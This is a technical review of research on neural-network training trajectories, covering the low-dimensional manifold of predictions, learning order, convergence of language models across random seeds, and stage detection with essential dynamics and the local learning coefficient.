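The runs might look alike because they all begin by assigning nearly equal probability to every class. To test other starting points, Mao and colleagues trained networks to fit random labels on the CIFAR-10 images, then continued training with the correct labels. They did this for three sets of random labels, using AllCNN with one training recipe and ten random weight initializations.

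The shortest path from a set of random labels to the truth stays at least about 0.83 from ignorance, but the networks came much closer, to between 0.1 and 0.5. By a progress of about 0.27, usually within three epochs, most were within 0.15 of normally trained networks. Different runs joined the usual path at different points, so the networks did not first forget all the wrong labels and then start again. Three dimensions gave an explained stress of more than 87% for the whole experiment.

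This is good evidence that the common path attracts networks from elsewhere, with two qualifications. The threshold of 0.15 is about the typical distance between runs with different configurations, so a network counts as "joining" the path if it comes as close to it as two ordinary runs are to each other. On test images, the networks approached the usual path in the middle of training but then left it and ended with a higher test error. The false start had a lasting effect on what they learned, even though little of that effect remained in their predictions on the training images.

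### Missing runs and stray points

About a quarter of the original configurations (824 of 3,120) are missing from the map, which leaves large ResNets and ViTs under-represented. According to the paper's text, they were excluded because of numerical errors during training, but according to a figure caption, they never got below 90% error, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. The second reason would matter more, because removing networks that failed to learn makes the rest more likely to end up in the same place. The finding therefore applies only to successful training.

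About 1,500 of the remaining checkpoints also lie well away from the main path. They are only 1% of all checkpoints, but they come from 370 runs, or 16% of the runs. They have an error of 90% and a distance from truth of more than 2. This distance is half the cross-entropy loss, so their loss is above 4. Uniform guessing would give a loss of 2.3, so these networks are making wrong predictions with high confidence.

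Early in training, the stray points came mainly from SGD with large batches, and later mainly from Adam. None came from AllCNN. More than half of the networks that left the common path still reached zero training error eventually. Mao and colleagues conclude that further training brings these networks back to the path, but not all of the others recovered.

### What explained stress can hide

Explained stress can be high even when networks take different paths. Suppose 100 runs start at one point and end at another, two units away, and each makes a detour of one unit in its own direction. If we record each run at the start, middle and end, the shared direction has an eigenvalue of 200, and nearly all the detour directions have eigenvalues of 1. A single coordinate then has an explained stress of 95%, although every run took a different route and the coordinate explains only 67% of the variance.

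The distances between runs are therefore better evidence of a shared path than the 76% figure. Low dimensionality also has to be compared with what chance would produce, since random walks can have a few dominant components too.

Raw distances also give a weaker result than explained stress, since ten dimensions reproduced only 56% of them on test images. That share fell to 52% when the team placed the test predictions on axes calculated from the training predictions. The directions in which networks differ on training images therefore account for most of what ten dimensions can capture on test images.

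Ordinary PCA is a useful check because it doesn't depend on InPCA's distance or its unusual coordinates. When PCA was applied directly to the predicted probabilities, three components explained 91% of the variance on the training images and 86% on the test images. Separate detours like those in the example would have to be small for these figures to be so high. Compared with InPCA, PCA placed the architectures further apart and the geodesic closer to them, and it hid the stray points. The low dimensionality therefore appears with both methods, but how close particular runs look depends on how one measures distance.

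Mao and colleagues also recalculated the map's axes from only 50 of the 50,000 training images and placed the original checkpoints on them. The new axes still reproduced the distances well. On test images, however, small samples gave worse and more diffuse maps.

### Different weights, similar predictions

The low-dimensional result does not hold for weights. Mao and colleagues found that a few principal components could not explain the variation in weights among networks with the same configuration but different random initializations. The share explained by the top components fell in proportion to the number of initializations.

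This happens because random lists of millions of weights are almost at right angles to each other. If S networks start from lists of similar length, their starting points differ along S − 1 directions that are about equally important. Three components can capture only 3/(S − 1) of the variance, which is a third for ten networks and 3% for 100. Training would have to erase most of the starting weights to change this. In prediction space, by contrast, almost all the random networks start near ignorance.

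Networks can be low-dimensional in prediction space without being low-dimensional in weight space, and vice versa. Networks that make identical predictions can be scattered across weight space because their hidden units are ordered differently, while weights that vary in only a few directions can produce predictions that curve through many dimensions.

Language models show the same contrast within a single run. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints, and described each checkpoint by the log-probabilities it gave to about 10,000 texts. Late in training, the squared distance that the weights had moved grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, as in a random walk. The squared distance for the log-probabilities grew roughly as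 the number of steps to the power 0.2, so ten times as many steps multiplied it by only about 1.6, compared with about 10 for the weights.

The predictions have a higher dimension under a different definition, however. Fractal dimension measures how jagged a path is, and Kishino and colleagues estimate it at about 2 for the weights and 10 for the log-probabilities. The prediction path stays in a small region but keeps folding back on itself. These movements would barely affect explained stress because they are small compared with the distance covered since the start of training. A path can therefore have few important directions at a large scale and still have a complicated shape at a small scale.

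*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the finding about weights. It reports that networks with the same architecture share a few important weight directions, whatever their task or starting weights. The analysis covered more than 1,200 models, including 500 vision transformers and 500 small add-ons for the language model Mistral-7B.

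Mao and colleagues treated all of a network's weights as one long list, whereas Kaushik and colleagues pooled the rows or columns of each layer's weight matrix across networks and looked for shared directions. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units with 100 incoming weights each, and every unit's weights, in every network, are a combination of the same ten directions. The shared subspace has ten dimensions, but specifying the layer in each network still takes ten coefficients per unit, so the complete lists of weights could spread over 10,000 dimensions.

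Many of the models also had a common origin. The add-ons for Mistral-7B, for example, all modify the same pretrained model, which makes shared directions more likely. Kaushik and colleagues include networks trained from scratch too, but they acknowledge that their theoretical argument best fits collections of models that share pretrained weights and doesn't prove universality.

### A map rebuilt from four points

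Mao and colleagues offer a simple interpretation of the three main dimensions. One is the direction from ignorance to truth, since every run starts near ignorance and ends near truth. Another is the direction in which runs leave ignorance as they learn easy images, which is similar across runs. The third is the direction in which they approach truth as they learn the hardest images, which is also similar across runs.

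To test the idea, they built a new map from just four points: ignorance, truth, and average predictions at an early and a late level of progress. For progress s, the average is

P(s) = (1/Z) Σ exp(−(s′ − s)²/(2σ²)) P′

where P′ is the prediction of a network with progress s′, σ is 0.05, and Z makes the weights add up to 1. For an average at 0.2, a network at 0.25 counts 0.61 times as much as one at exactly 0.2, and a network at 0.35 counts only 0.01 times as much. Four points can have at most three coordinates, and the team then placed the other checkpoints on these axes.

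With the average points at 0.2 and 0.8, the new map looked much like the original after rotation. In both maps, the ResNets were near ConvMixer and far from the fully connected networks. The three new coordinates also reproduced the raw distances about as well as the first eight coordinates of the original map.

This describes the manifold neatly but explains it less well. The team left out the confidently wrong checkpoints and calculated the two averages from the same networks it mapped. A harder test would be to calculate the averages from one architecture and see how well the axes work for the others. The four points also don't explain why the networks bend in the same directions.

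### Easy images before hard ones

One possible reason is that networks learn images in the same order. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained many copies of a network from different random starts and recorded what share of the copies classified each image correctly at each epoch. Most images were classified correctly by nearly all the copies or by almost none, and images moved from the second group to the first as training went on. If the copies were 60% accurate and learned images independently, most images would instead be classified correctly by about 60% of the copies.

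The pattern appeared in 27 ResNets trained on ImageNet, in networks trained on several other image collections, and in networks that classified short texts. It also held across architectures. Stronger networks first learned the images that weaker ones could learn, then learned others. Even networks trained on separate random parts of a data set learned the test images in almost the same order.

The learning order depends on both the data and the learning method. AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, learned the same images in a different order from the networks. Hacohen and colleagues also constructed artificial images that networks learned in no common order, and found that different networks memorised randomly labelled images in different orders.

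Mao and colleagues report that training on random labels also produces a low-dimensional manifold. If networks memorise random labels in different orders, low dimensionality does not require a shared learning order. A shared order may still explain why runs on real data stay so close together and bend away from the geodesic in the same direction.

### Common starts and strong directions in the data

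Mao and colleagues give more weight to two other causes. The networks all start near ignorance, and the data vary mostly along a few strong directions. They call such data "sloppy". Photographs are an example, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours.

To separate the two causes, the team generated 5,000 artificial training examples with 200 numbers each. In the sloppy version, each direction had 61% of the variance of the one before, so the first six held 95% of the total. In the other version, the directions were almost equal, and the weakest had 82% of the variance of the strongest. A small fixed network assigned each example to one of five classes, and they trained 160 configurations of fully connected networks to reproduce those labels.

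With standard starting weights, both versions produced low-dimensional manifolds. The main text gives an explained stress of 87% in ten dimensions, while the appendix gives 99%. On either figure, a low-dimensional manifold does not require strong directions in the data. The scores were even slightly lower for the sloppy data.

The team then used much larger random starting weights, so that networks began with confident but arbitrary answers. They compared sets of 200 runs that began in up to ten different regions of prediction space. With ten regions, ten dimensions still explained 85%, but the first few explained less than when all the runs began together. The sloppy data did help in this case. Runs trained on it quickly merged even when they began in different regions, and the first three dimensions explained more than with the nearly uniform data.

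The runs are low-dimensional as a whole, but not at every moment. Neither the 200 starting predictions nor the predictions after 0.5% of training lay near a low-dimensional surface, but later training brought them together.

### Why linear models behave the same way

In 2025, Mao and colleagues studied linear models, where they could calculate the training path rather than only observe it. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, with no hidden units. They argue that linear models are a reasonable stand-in for deep networks because, when trained on CIFAR-10, both covered similar regions of prediction space. Axes calculated from the linear networks alone also represented the deep networks fairly well, though not as well as the deep networks' own axes.

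For a linear model trained on squared errors, the errors separate into independent directions. After t steps, the error in direction i is

rᵢ(t) = (1 − αλᵢ)ᵗ rᵢ(0)

where α is the learning rate and λᵢ is the strength of that direction in the data. With a learning rate of 0.5, three directions of different strengths behave like this:

| Strength λ | Error left after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
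|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |

The model learns strong directions first and weak ones later, much as deep networks learn easy images before hard ones. Two models that start with the same predictions follow exactly the same path, regardless of the data.

The formula also helps explain the experiments with artificial data. If all directions are equally strong, every error shrinks at the same rate and the path is a straight line. Models that start in the same place then all follow the same line, so their paths span a single dimension. Unequal strengths bend the path, which fits the slightly lower scores for sloppy data. If the models start in different places and all directions are equally strong, each model follows its own straight line, and the lines meet only at the end. With sloppy data, differences in the strong directions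 disappear within a few steps, so the paths merge early. Differences in the weak directions are small from the beginning, because those directions have little influence on the predictions.

Mao and colleagues show that the number of dimensions depends on how steeply the strengths fall, how large the true weights are compared with the initial ones, and how many steps training takes. The initial differences matter in about ln(2αT)/c directions, where T is the number of steps and each direction's strength is e⁻ᶜ times that of the one before. For α = 1 and T = 1,000, this is about 15 directions if c is 0.5 and 76 if c is 0.1.

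They also calculated that fewer than three dimensions capture 95% of the variance over a broad range of settings when the true weights are at least about nine times as large as the initial ones. This condition corresponds to starting near ignorance, because small initial weights put every model near the same starting point. With larger initial weights, long training and nearly uniform data, the number of dimensions could exceed 30.

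In the later paper, Mao and colleagues write that their previous experiments showed no low-dimensional manifold for networks started very far from the usual point. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier paper, which reports 85% in ten dimensions for the artificial data and more than 87% in three for networks that first learned random labels. Both papers report that a wider spread of starting points requires more dimensions, which is the safer conclusion.

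The linear analysis does not explain why such different architectures have similar paths. It treats each architecture as a fixed rule for how learning one example affects the predictions for another. Each rule has its own strong and weak directions, and the combined paths have few dimensions only if, for every rule, strength falls quickly from the strongest direction to the weakest. Mao and colleagues infer that this must be true of the networks they mapped, but they did not measure it. The analysis also assumes that the rule stays the same during training, but in deep networks it can change.

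### Other tasks and ways of learning

In *A Picture of the Space of Typical Learnable Tasks*, Ramesh, Mao and colleagues (2022) asked whether networks trained on different tasks also share a manifold. They trained five networks on each of six parts of ImageNet. To compare the networks, they gave each one a new output layer covering all 1,000 classes, based on the average activations for each class. Three InPCA dimensions gave an explained stress of 80% for 2,430 points. However, 600 of these points were averages calculated from the networks' predictions, which may have raised the explained stress by adding points to the middle of each bundle of runs.

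Networks trained on one task made surprising progress on others, especially when the training task had varied classes. With contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognise altered versions of the same image, networks followed paths similar to those of ordinary training. Networks trained by episodic meta-learning, which uses a long series of small tasks, ended with similar predictions, but their paths were about 40 times as long when each task had only a few classes.

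### Do language models share a path?

Studies of language models have used other measures, which test whether models stay close during training more directly than they test the number of dimensions. The studies' results are mixed.

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained models of three architectures (transformer, Mamba and RWKV) from six random initializations each. All 18 models were trained on the same text in the same order for 4,000 steps. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities that any two models assigned to a large set of words had a correlation of at least 0.93.

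The models also went through similar phases. Their predictions first resembled the frequencies of single words, then those of word pairs, then those of longer sequences. Larger models trained on other text showed the same progression, across more than 1,400 checkpoints in all. This is the closest parallel to the shared order that Hacohen and colleagues found in image classifiers.

In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found a more complicated pattern in Pythia models of 14 to 410 million weights. They compared five random starts at each size using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The models stayed near uniform guessing until about step 16, then became much more alike by step 256 as they learned word frequencies. They diverged sharply until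 about step 2,000, when they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun.

The loss fell throughout, so the models were improving while they became less alike. They agreed most on common words and on grammatical words such as "the". On rare words, they agreed less at the end than at the start.

The two studies are compatible because two models' log-probabilities can be highly correlated even when their probabilities differ. Fehlauer and colleagues give the example of two models that have learned only word frequencies, one of them more confident than the other. Their log-probabilities would have a correlation close to 1, but the divergence between the models would not be zero. The correlation of 0.93 shows that the models assign high probability to broadly the same words, although the divergence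 shows that the probabilities themselves differ.

The sharp separation is evidence against a single narrow path for language models, but it does not rule out a low-dimensional manifold, because paths can separate within a plane. Fehlauer and colleagues compared models after equal numbers of training steps rather than at equal progress, so differences in learning speed could account for part of the separation.

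Kishino and colleagues made the closest equivalent to Mao and colleagues' map by applying PCA jointly to the log-probabilities of five Pythia models, with 410 million to 6.9 billion weights, at all their checkpoints. The models' paths overlapped in the leading components, as those of the small and large ResNets did, but separated in the later components, which looked more like noise. At the end of training, models of different sizes were 0.15 to 1.7 bits per byte of text apart, compared with about 0.1 for models of the same size with different random starting weights. Size therefore affects the final predictions more than the starting weights do, even though the broad path is similar.

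Kishino and colleagues left out two of the nine random starts for the 410-million-weight model because of spikes in the loss. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers fifty Pythia training runs, treats the same two as outliers. It divides the training of small models into a series of states and uses these to assess the larger model's runs. This method identified the underperforming runs, but it needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps for reliable predictions. The small models' training paths therefore carried some information about the larger model, but too late in training to be much use as an early warning.

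## How does essential dynamics locate stages of training?

Mao and colleagues compared the paths of many networks. Researchers can also look for stages of training in the shape of a single network's path, using essential dynamics, the method Amadei and colleagues applied to protein simulations. A clear bend in the path may mark the moment when one kind of learning gives way to another.

*The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) takes its guiding image from the biologist C. H. Waddington, who in 1957 pictured a developing cell as moving down a landscape, from an unspecialised state at the top to its final form at the bottom. No two cells take exactly the same route, but cells of one type pass the same landmarks. The paper looks for such landmarks in the training of two small transformers, using essential dynamics together with the local learning coefficient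 (LLC), a measure of model complexity.

### From outputs to a smooth curve

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a fixed set of inputs and record the network's outputs on them at every checkpoint.
2. Put the outputs from each checkpoint into one column of a table.
3. Apply PCA and keep three components, so that each checkpoint becomes a point in three dimensions.
4. Smooth each coordinate over time to get a continuous curve, and plot the curve in each pair of components (1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3).

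Smoothing replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it. This is necessary because the later steps measure changes in curvature, which small jumps between checkpoints would otherwise obscure. But smoothing can also round off a real corner or make noise look like a bend.

The number of checkpoints also affects how sharp a turn looks. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* found a sharp corner in similar plots for models with up to 13 billion weights. Hoogland and colleagues saved far more checkpoints of their small language model and found a smooth bend at the corresponding place.

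### Circles, vertices and cusps

The osculating circle at a point on a smooth plane curve is the circle that fits the curve most closely there. The more tightly the curve bends, the smaller the circle. As the point moves along the curve, the circle's centre traces a second curve, called the evolute.

A vertex is a point where the curvature changes from rising to falling, or the reverse. The centre of the osculating circle stops there and turns back, so the evolute has a sharp tip. On a plot with many osculating circles, those near a vertex almost coincide and form a dark ring.

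The peak of the curve y = 1 − x² is a vertex. Its osculating circle has its centre at (0, ½) and a radius of ½. The squared distance from this centre to a point (t, 1 − t²) on the curve is

t² + (½ − t²)² = ¼ + t⁴

At t = 0.1, this has changed by only 0.0001 from its value at the peak. The squared distance from (0, 0) has changed by 0.0099, about a hundred times as much. Close to a vertex, then, the curve behaves almost as if it were in orbit around the centre of the circle. (The paper's appendix uses the same example but at one point misprints the centre as (0, 1), which is the peak itself.)

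At a cusp, the path stops and then continues in a new direction. Formally, its velocity and acceleration are both zero. Hoogland and colleagues treat a cusp as a vertex whose osculating circle has shrunk to a point. In practice, they look for places where the path changes direction abruptly.

An ellipse has four vertices, and most curves with a bend have at least one, so a single vertex in a single plot is weak evidence that anything happened in training. Hoogland and colleagues attach no meaning to such a vertex.

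### Forms

They look instead for a "form", a term adapted from the mathematician René Thom. A form consists of a moment in training and a point in the three-dimensional space. At that moment, the curve must have a vertex or a cusp in all three plots, and the three centres must be projections of the same three-dimensional point. For example, if the centre is (5, 2) in the plot of components 1 and 2, and (5, 7) in the plot of components 1 and 3, it must be (2, 7) in the plot of components 2 and 3. The form's point is then (5, 2, 7).

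Each point in this space corresponds to a set of outputs, so one can read a form as a network's predictions, even if no network ever made them. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that a form represents a rule of thumb that is easy to learn but not the best solution. Training first pulls the network quickly towards the form. Once the network has gained what it can from the rule, it circles the form at a nearly constant distance while it slowly learns other things.

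Taken literally, the definition is much stricter than this picture suggests. Let g₁, g₂ and g₃ be the squared gaps between the network and the form along the three components. A vertex in one plot means that the sum of two gaps is momentarily constant, with its first three derivatives equal to zero. If that is true of g₁ + g₂, g₁ + g₃ and g₂ + g₃, it must be true of each gap separately. For a network coordinate γ and a form coordinate q, it follows that

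(γ − q)γ′ = 0 and (γ′)² + (γ − q)γ″ = 0

The left-hand equation holds if the coordinate has stopped changing or equals q. If it equals q, the right-hand equation becomes (γ′)² = 0, so the coordinate has stopped changing in that case too. An exact form therefore requires the curve to stop in all three dimensions at once.

Hoogland and colleagues derive these equations but check only the left one. They report that their trajectories never stop completely, so their forms can only be approximate.

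The appendix also gives a looser definition, which only requires the three-dimensional curve to follow a sphere around the form very closely. Almost every point on a smooth three-dimensional curve passes this test, because a sphere has four adjustable numbers (its radius and the three coordinates of its centre) and the test sets four conditions. It is safer to read a reported form as a moment when the three plots bend at about the same time, around centres that roughly agree.

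### The local learning coefficient

The LLC does not use PCA at all. It measures how quickly the set of good weights shrinks as one demands a lower loss. Suppose the loss has a minimum of zero, and consider all the nearby weights with a loss below a small number ε. Their volume is roughly proportional to ε raised to some power, and that power is the LLC. For a single weight w, it works out like this:

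| Loss near the minimum | Width of the range with loss below ε | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | ½ |
| 100w² | 0.2ε^(1/2) | ½ |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | ¼ |
| Does not depend on w | Stays the same | 0 |

If the loss is a sum of such terms for different weights, their LLCs add. A network's LLC is half its number of weights if the loss depends on each weight independently and quadratically, and lower if some weights matter less or not at all. The LLC depends on how the valley's shape changes as one approaches the bottom, not on how steep the valley is, which is why the rows for w² and 100w² have the same LLC.

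Nobody can calculate the LLC of a transformer exactly, so researchers estimate it by sampling. They run a noisy version of training from a checkpoint, with a restoring force that keeps the weights nearby. They average the loss over this run, subtract the checkpoint's loss, and multiply by a constant. If the weights can move in many directions without changing the loss, the average stays close to the checkpoint's loss and the estimate is low.

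Hoogland and colleagues divide training into stages by estimating the LLC at many checkpoints, smoothing the result, and finding plateaus, where the curve is momentarily flat. Each plateau is a boundary between two stages. They measure the slope against the logarithm of the training step because changes slow down as training goes on.

When the LLC rises before a plateau and falls after it, the boundary is easy to find because the slope passes through zero. When the LLC rises both before and after, the slope may never reach zero, so the researchers have to choose how small a slope counts as a plateau. The boundaries also depend on the spacing of the checkpoints and the amount of smoothing.

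The theory behind the LLC applies only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training usually isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that their method goes beyond what the theory justifies, but they defend it because the estimates are stable and the stages match changes they can measure in other ways.

### Stages of a small language model

Both experiments concern in-context learning, a model's ability to do better on a task by using earlier parts of its input, without any change to its weights. The language model had two layers of attention heads and about three million weights, and trained for 50,000 steps on a varied collection of text. Plateaus in the LLC divided its training into five stages:

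| Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the model acquired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which tokens tend to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Use of token positions; common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No major change found |

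Completing a repeated pair of tokens, such as "the cat", takes two attention heads. A head in the first layer adds information about the previous token to each position, and an induction head in the second layer uses this information to find the token that followed the current one earlier in the text.

Some of these changes happened close to the stage boundaries. Around step 900, the model's predictions came closest to the actual frequencies of token pairs. Deleting the model's information about token positions affected its loss only after that point. A one-layer model went through both changes at the same step.

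Other matches are less exact. The heads that later became induction heads began to connect with the first layer near the start of the second stage, long before they had any visible effect. Hoogland and colleagues also drew the boundaries first and then searched for changes within each stage. A network learns so much that such a search might find something in almost any interval, although they found nothing notable in the last one. Repeating the search with randomly placed boundaries would show whether the LLC's boundaries match changes in the network better than arbitrary ones do.

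Essential dynamics found fewer landmarks than the LLC. The three components explained 56%, 15% and 7% of the variance. Hoogland and colleagues found forms at steps 7,000 and 17,700, shortly after the LLC boundaries at 6,500 and 17,000, but none at 900 or 8,500. Missing the boundary at 900 is a notable failure, because it has some of the best independent support.

Hoogland and colleagues interpreted the forms by looking at where each form's output was unusually high or low. The output of the form at step 7,000 was high where the next token begins with a space, and so starts a new word, and low where the next token continues the current word. They describe this form as a rule of thumb that favours short words.

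But this form has the coordinates (99, −5, 14), so it lies almost exactly along the first component. The two have the same pattern of high and low values. The preference for new words may therefore be a feature of the whole run and have little to do with step 7,000.

The form at step 17,700 is more convincing. Its extreme values are concentrated on the repeated token pairs that induction heads complete, and it appears just as the stage in which those heads develop ends. It also has sizeable coordinates on all three components, and its pattern differs from the second component's, so it doesn't just duplicate one of the axes.

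The plots agree approximately. At step 7,000, the model's coordinate on the first component was 109 and the form's was 99. At step 17,700, the values were −31 and −21. On the second component, both were 33.

### Stages of a regression model

The other transformer had about 50,000 weights and learned linear regression in context. Each sequence contains several examples, each with a list of numbers x as input and a number y as output. A hidden rule produces y by multiplying each number in x by a fixed coefficient, summing the results and adding some noise. The model has to predict each y from its x and the earlier examples. The rule changes from one sequence to the next, so the model can't memorise it.

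The LLC again gave five stages, over 500,000 training steps:

| Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | The model learned to predict about zero for every input |
| 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | It learned to use the earlier examples |
| 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | It improved on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones |
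| 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The same specialisation continued |
| 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No major change found |

Predicting zero is the best strategy for a model that ignores the examples, because positive and negative rules are equally likely. The language model started similarly, by learning to predict each token from only the one before it.

The two stages with a falling LLC are the most interesting because the loss hardly changes during them. Many of the weights in the model's normalisation layers, which rescale its activations, went to zero, and the model's prediction came to depend on only a handful of directions. Many other weights then stop affecting the output, which would lower the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation but have not shown that it is the cause.

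They trained this model from five random starts. The boundaries moved slightly between runs, but the stages always came in the same order. For one run, they also compared the LLC with the curvature of the loss. The curvature showed only two of the four boundaries, probably because it mostly reflects the few steepest directions.

In the same run, the three components explained 65%, 8% and 5% of the variance, and there were four forms:

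| Form at step | Nearest LLC boundary | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1,000 | 2.5 times as late |
| 34,500 | 40,000 | 14% earlier |
| 106,100 | 126,000 | 16% earlier |
| 168,900 | 126,000 | 34% later |

Hoogland and colleagues count the first three forms as support for the boundaries and suggest that the last one marks a division within a stage. This count is generous. Matching the form at step 2,500 to the boundary at step 1,000 means accepting any match within a factor of 2.5, and every step from 16,000 to the end of training is within that factor of some boundary. The forms at 34,500 and 106,100 are better matches, but both come thousands of steps before the LLC levels off. The paper also gives no coordinates for the form at step 2,500, so readers can't check whether its three centres coincide.

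A looser threshold for plateaus adds possible boundaries at steps 7,500, 23,000, 80,000 and 220,000. With eight boundaries in total, a form would be even more likely to fall near one by chance.

### Later versions without forms

This line of work soon dropped essential dynamics as a way to detect stages. The abstract of a conference version of the study, *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers* by Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, mentions only the LLC. In February 2025, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues released a revised preprint, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, which also relies on the LLC alone. Its appendices have no section on essential dynamics.

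According to a comment on the preprint, the team removed the essential dynamics material and developed it elsewhere. The comment does not say that the forms were wrong. Still, the revision kept the same stages, so they never depended on the forms.

The revision also reports similar stages in other training runs, including runs of the language model, for which the first version reported only one run. However, the claims about what the LLC means became more cautious. The published version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, drops the word "drives" from its title, and its abstract describes the evidence for a link as "suggestive".

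### Mapping 24 runs together

Carroll and colleagues, who had all worked on the first version of the Hoogland paper, used essential dynamics differently. They applied PCA to many runs at once and compared where the paths went, rather than searching for forms in one run.

They used the same kind of regression problem but limited the number of hidden rules, which they call tasks. One network saw sequences from a single task, another from two, and so on up to 32,768. A final network got a new random task for every sequence. Each of the 24 networks had 2.65 million weights, with the same starting values, and trained for 150,000 steps. The researchers saved 2,203 checkpoints of each.

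There are two good ways to solve this problem:

- **Ridge regression** estimates the rule from the examples in the sequence alone. It prefers small weights, so that a few noisy examples can't push the estimate too far. It works on tasks the network has never seen.
- **The task-memorising predictor** assumes that the rule is one of the training tasks. It takes a weighted average of them, in which a task counts for more if it fits the examples better. It is the most accurate method for the training tasks but can fail badly on others.

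To see the difference, suppose each input is a single number, the noise has a variance of 0.125 (the value in the experiment), and the only two training tasks are "multiply by 1" and "multiply by −1". The first example is x = 1, y = 0.5. Ridge regression estimates a multiplier of

(1 × 0.5)/(1² + 0.125) = 0.44

The task-memorising predictor gives "multiply by 1" a weight of exp(−0.5²/0.25), or 0.37, and "multiply by −1" a weight of exp(−1.5²/0.25), or 0.0001. Its estimate is the weighted average of 1 and −1, which is almost exactly 1. If the next input is 2, ridge regression predicts 0.89 and the task-memorising predictor predicts 2.00.

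The two methods come to agree on any training task as the number of examples grows. They also become more similar as the number of tasks grows, because a long enough list of random tasks includes something close to every possible rule.

Every network's training included the same first task, so Carroll and colleagues took all their fixed test sequences from it. They stacked the predictions from all runs into one table and applied PCA. Then they calculated what the two ideal methods would predict for the same sequences and placed these predictions on the finished map.

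The first two components explain only 27.5% of the variance, but both have a clear meaning. The first follows the loss on the shared task, so it mostly shows how far training has progressed. The second follows the difference between ridge regression and the task-memorising predictor. It depends most on the third, fourth and fifth predictions in each sequence, where a network has seen a few examples but not enough to determine the answer.

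It is not too surprising that PCA found this difference. Networks with few tasks end near one solution and networks with many tasks end near the other, so the contrast between them is a major source of variation in the table. The routes are more informative:

| Number of training tasks | Route on the map |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Directly to the task-memorising predictor |
| 6 or 8 | The same, with a slight bend towards ridge regression |
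| 16 to 128 | Towards ridge regression, then away to the task-memorising predictor |
| 182 or 256 | Towards ridge regression, then part of the way back |
| 362 or more | To ridge regression, where they stay |

Carroll and colleagues call the detour "transient ridge". In the middle range, a network first learns a method that works on new tasks, then loses it as it memorises the tasks it was trained on. The networks trained on 182 and 256 tasks were still improving very slowly when training stopped, so they might have moved further.

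A bend on a PCA plot could be an artefact, since even a random walk can produce one. Carroll and colleagues therefore tested the networks on tasks not used in training. With 16 to 128 training tasks, the loss on new tasks fell and then rose, and its lowest point coincided with the bend. That point came at step 2,570 with 16 tasks and at step 14,700 with 128. They also used all the predictions to measure each network's distance from the two ideal methods, so the detour is well established independently of the plot.

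The map's exact shape is less certain because it depends on which checkpoints are used. The researchers saved checkpoints both at regular intervals and more densely near the start. The checkpoints concentrated near the start gave a similar map on their own, but the regularly spaced ones alone gave a noticeably different one. The number of test sequences mattered much less, and 16 gave roughly the same paths as the full 512.

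### A trade-off between loss and complexity

Why would a network learn a method and then abandon it? Carroll and colleagues borrow an answer from Bayesian statistics, where one starts with many possible settings of the weights and updates their probabilities as data arrive. In that theory, the most probable region of weight space is the one with the lowest value of approximately

n × loss + LLC × log n

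where n is the number of examples. The part with the loss grows in proportion to n, while the part with the LLC grows much more slowly. Simple solutions therefore win when there are few examples, and accurate ones win when there are many.

Suppose the simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 100, and the complex one has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 120. The complex solution reduces the total loss by 0.01 per example but adds a complexity penalty of 20 × log n. With 10,000 examples, the reduction is 100 and the added penalty is 184, so the simple solution is better. The complex solution is better with 50,000 examples, when the reduction is 500 and the penalty is 216. The two are equal at about 20,000 examples. If the difference in loss were half as large, they would be equal at about 43,000.

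Ridge regression is the simple solution here. Memorising a longer list of tasks should take a more complex network and bring less benefit, since the two methods become more alike. With very few tasks, memorising is both simpler and more accurate, so the network should memorise them without first learning ridge regression. With more tasks, training should favour ridge regression at first and memorising later, and the switch should come later as the list grows. This happened in the runs with 16 to 128 tasks.

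The measurements partly support the account. The difference in loss between the ideal methods does shrink as the number of tasks increases. Among networks that ended up memorising, the LLC rose with the number of tasks and overtook the LLC of ridge regression at about the point where detours began. But above 32 tasks it stopped rising, which Carroll and colleagues did not expect. They suspect these networks had not fully memorised their tasks.

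They measured those LLCs at the end of training, although the switch happens much earlier. When they followed the LLC through training, it jumped near the switch in some runs with task counts towards the lower end of the middle range, as the account predicts. The jump was weak or absent in runs with more tasks, where the switch came at about the time the LLC was falling in all the networks. That fall may have hidden the jump.

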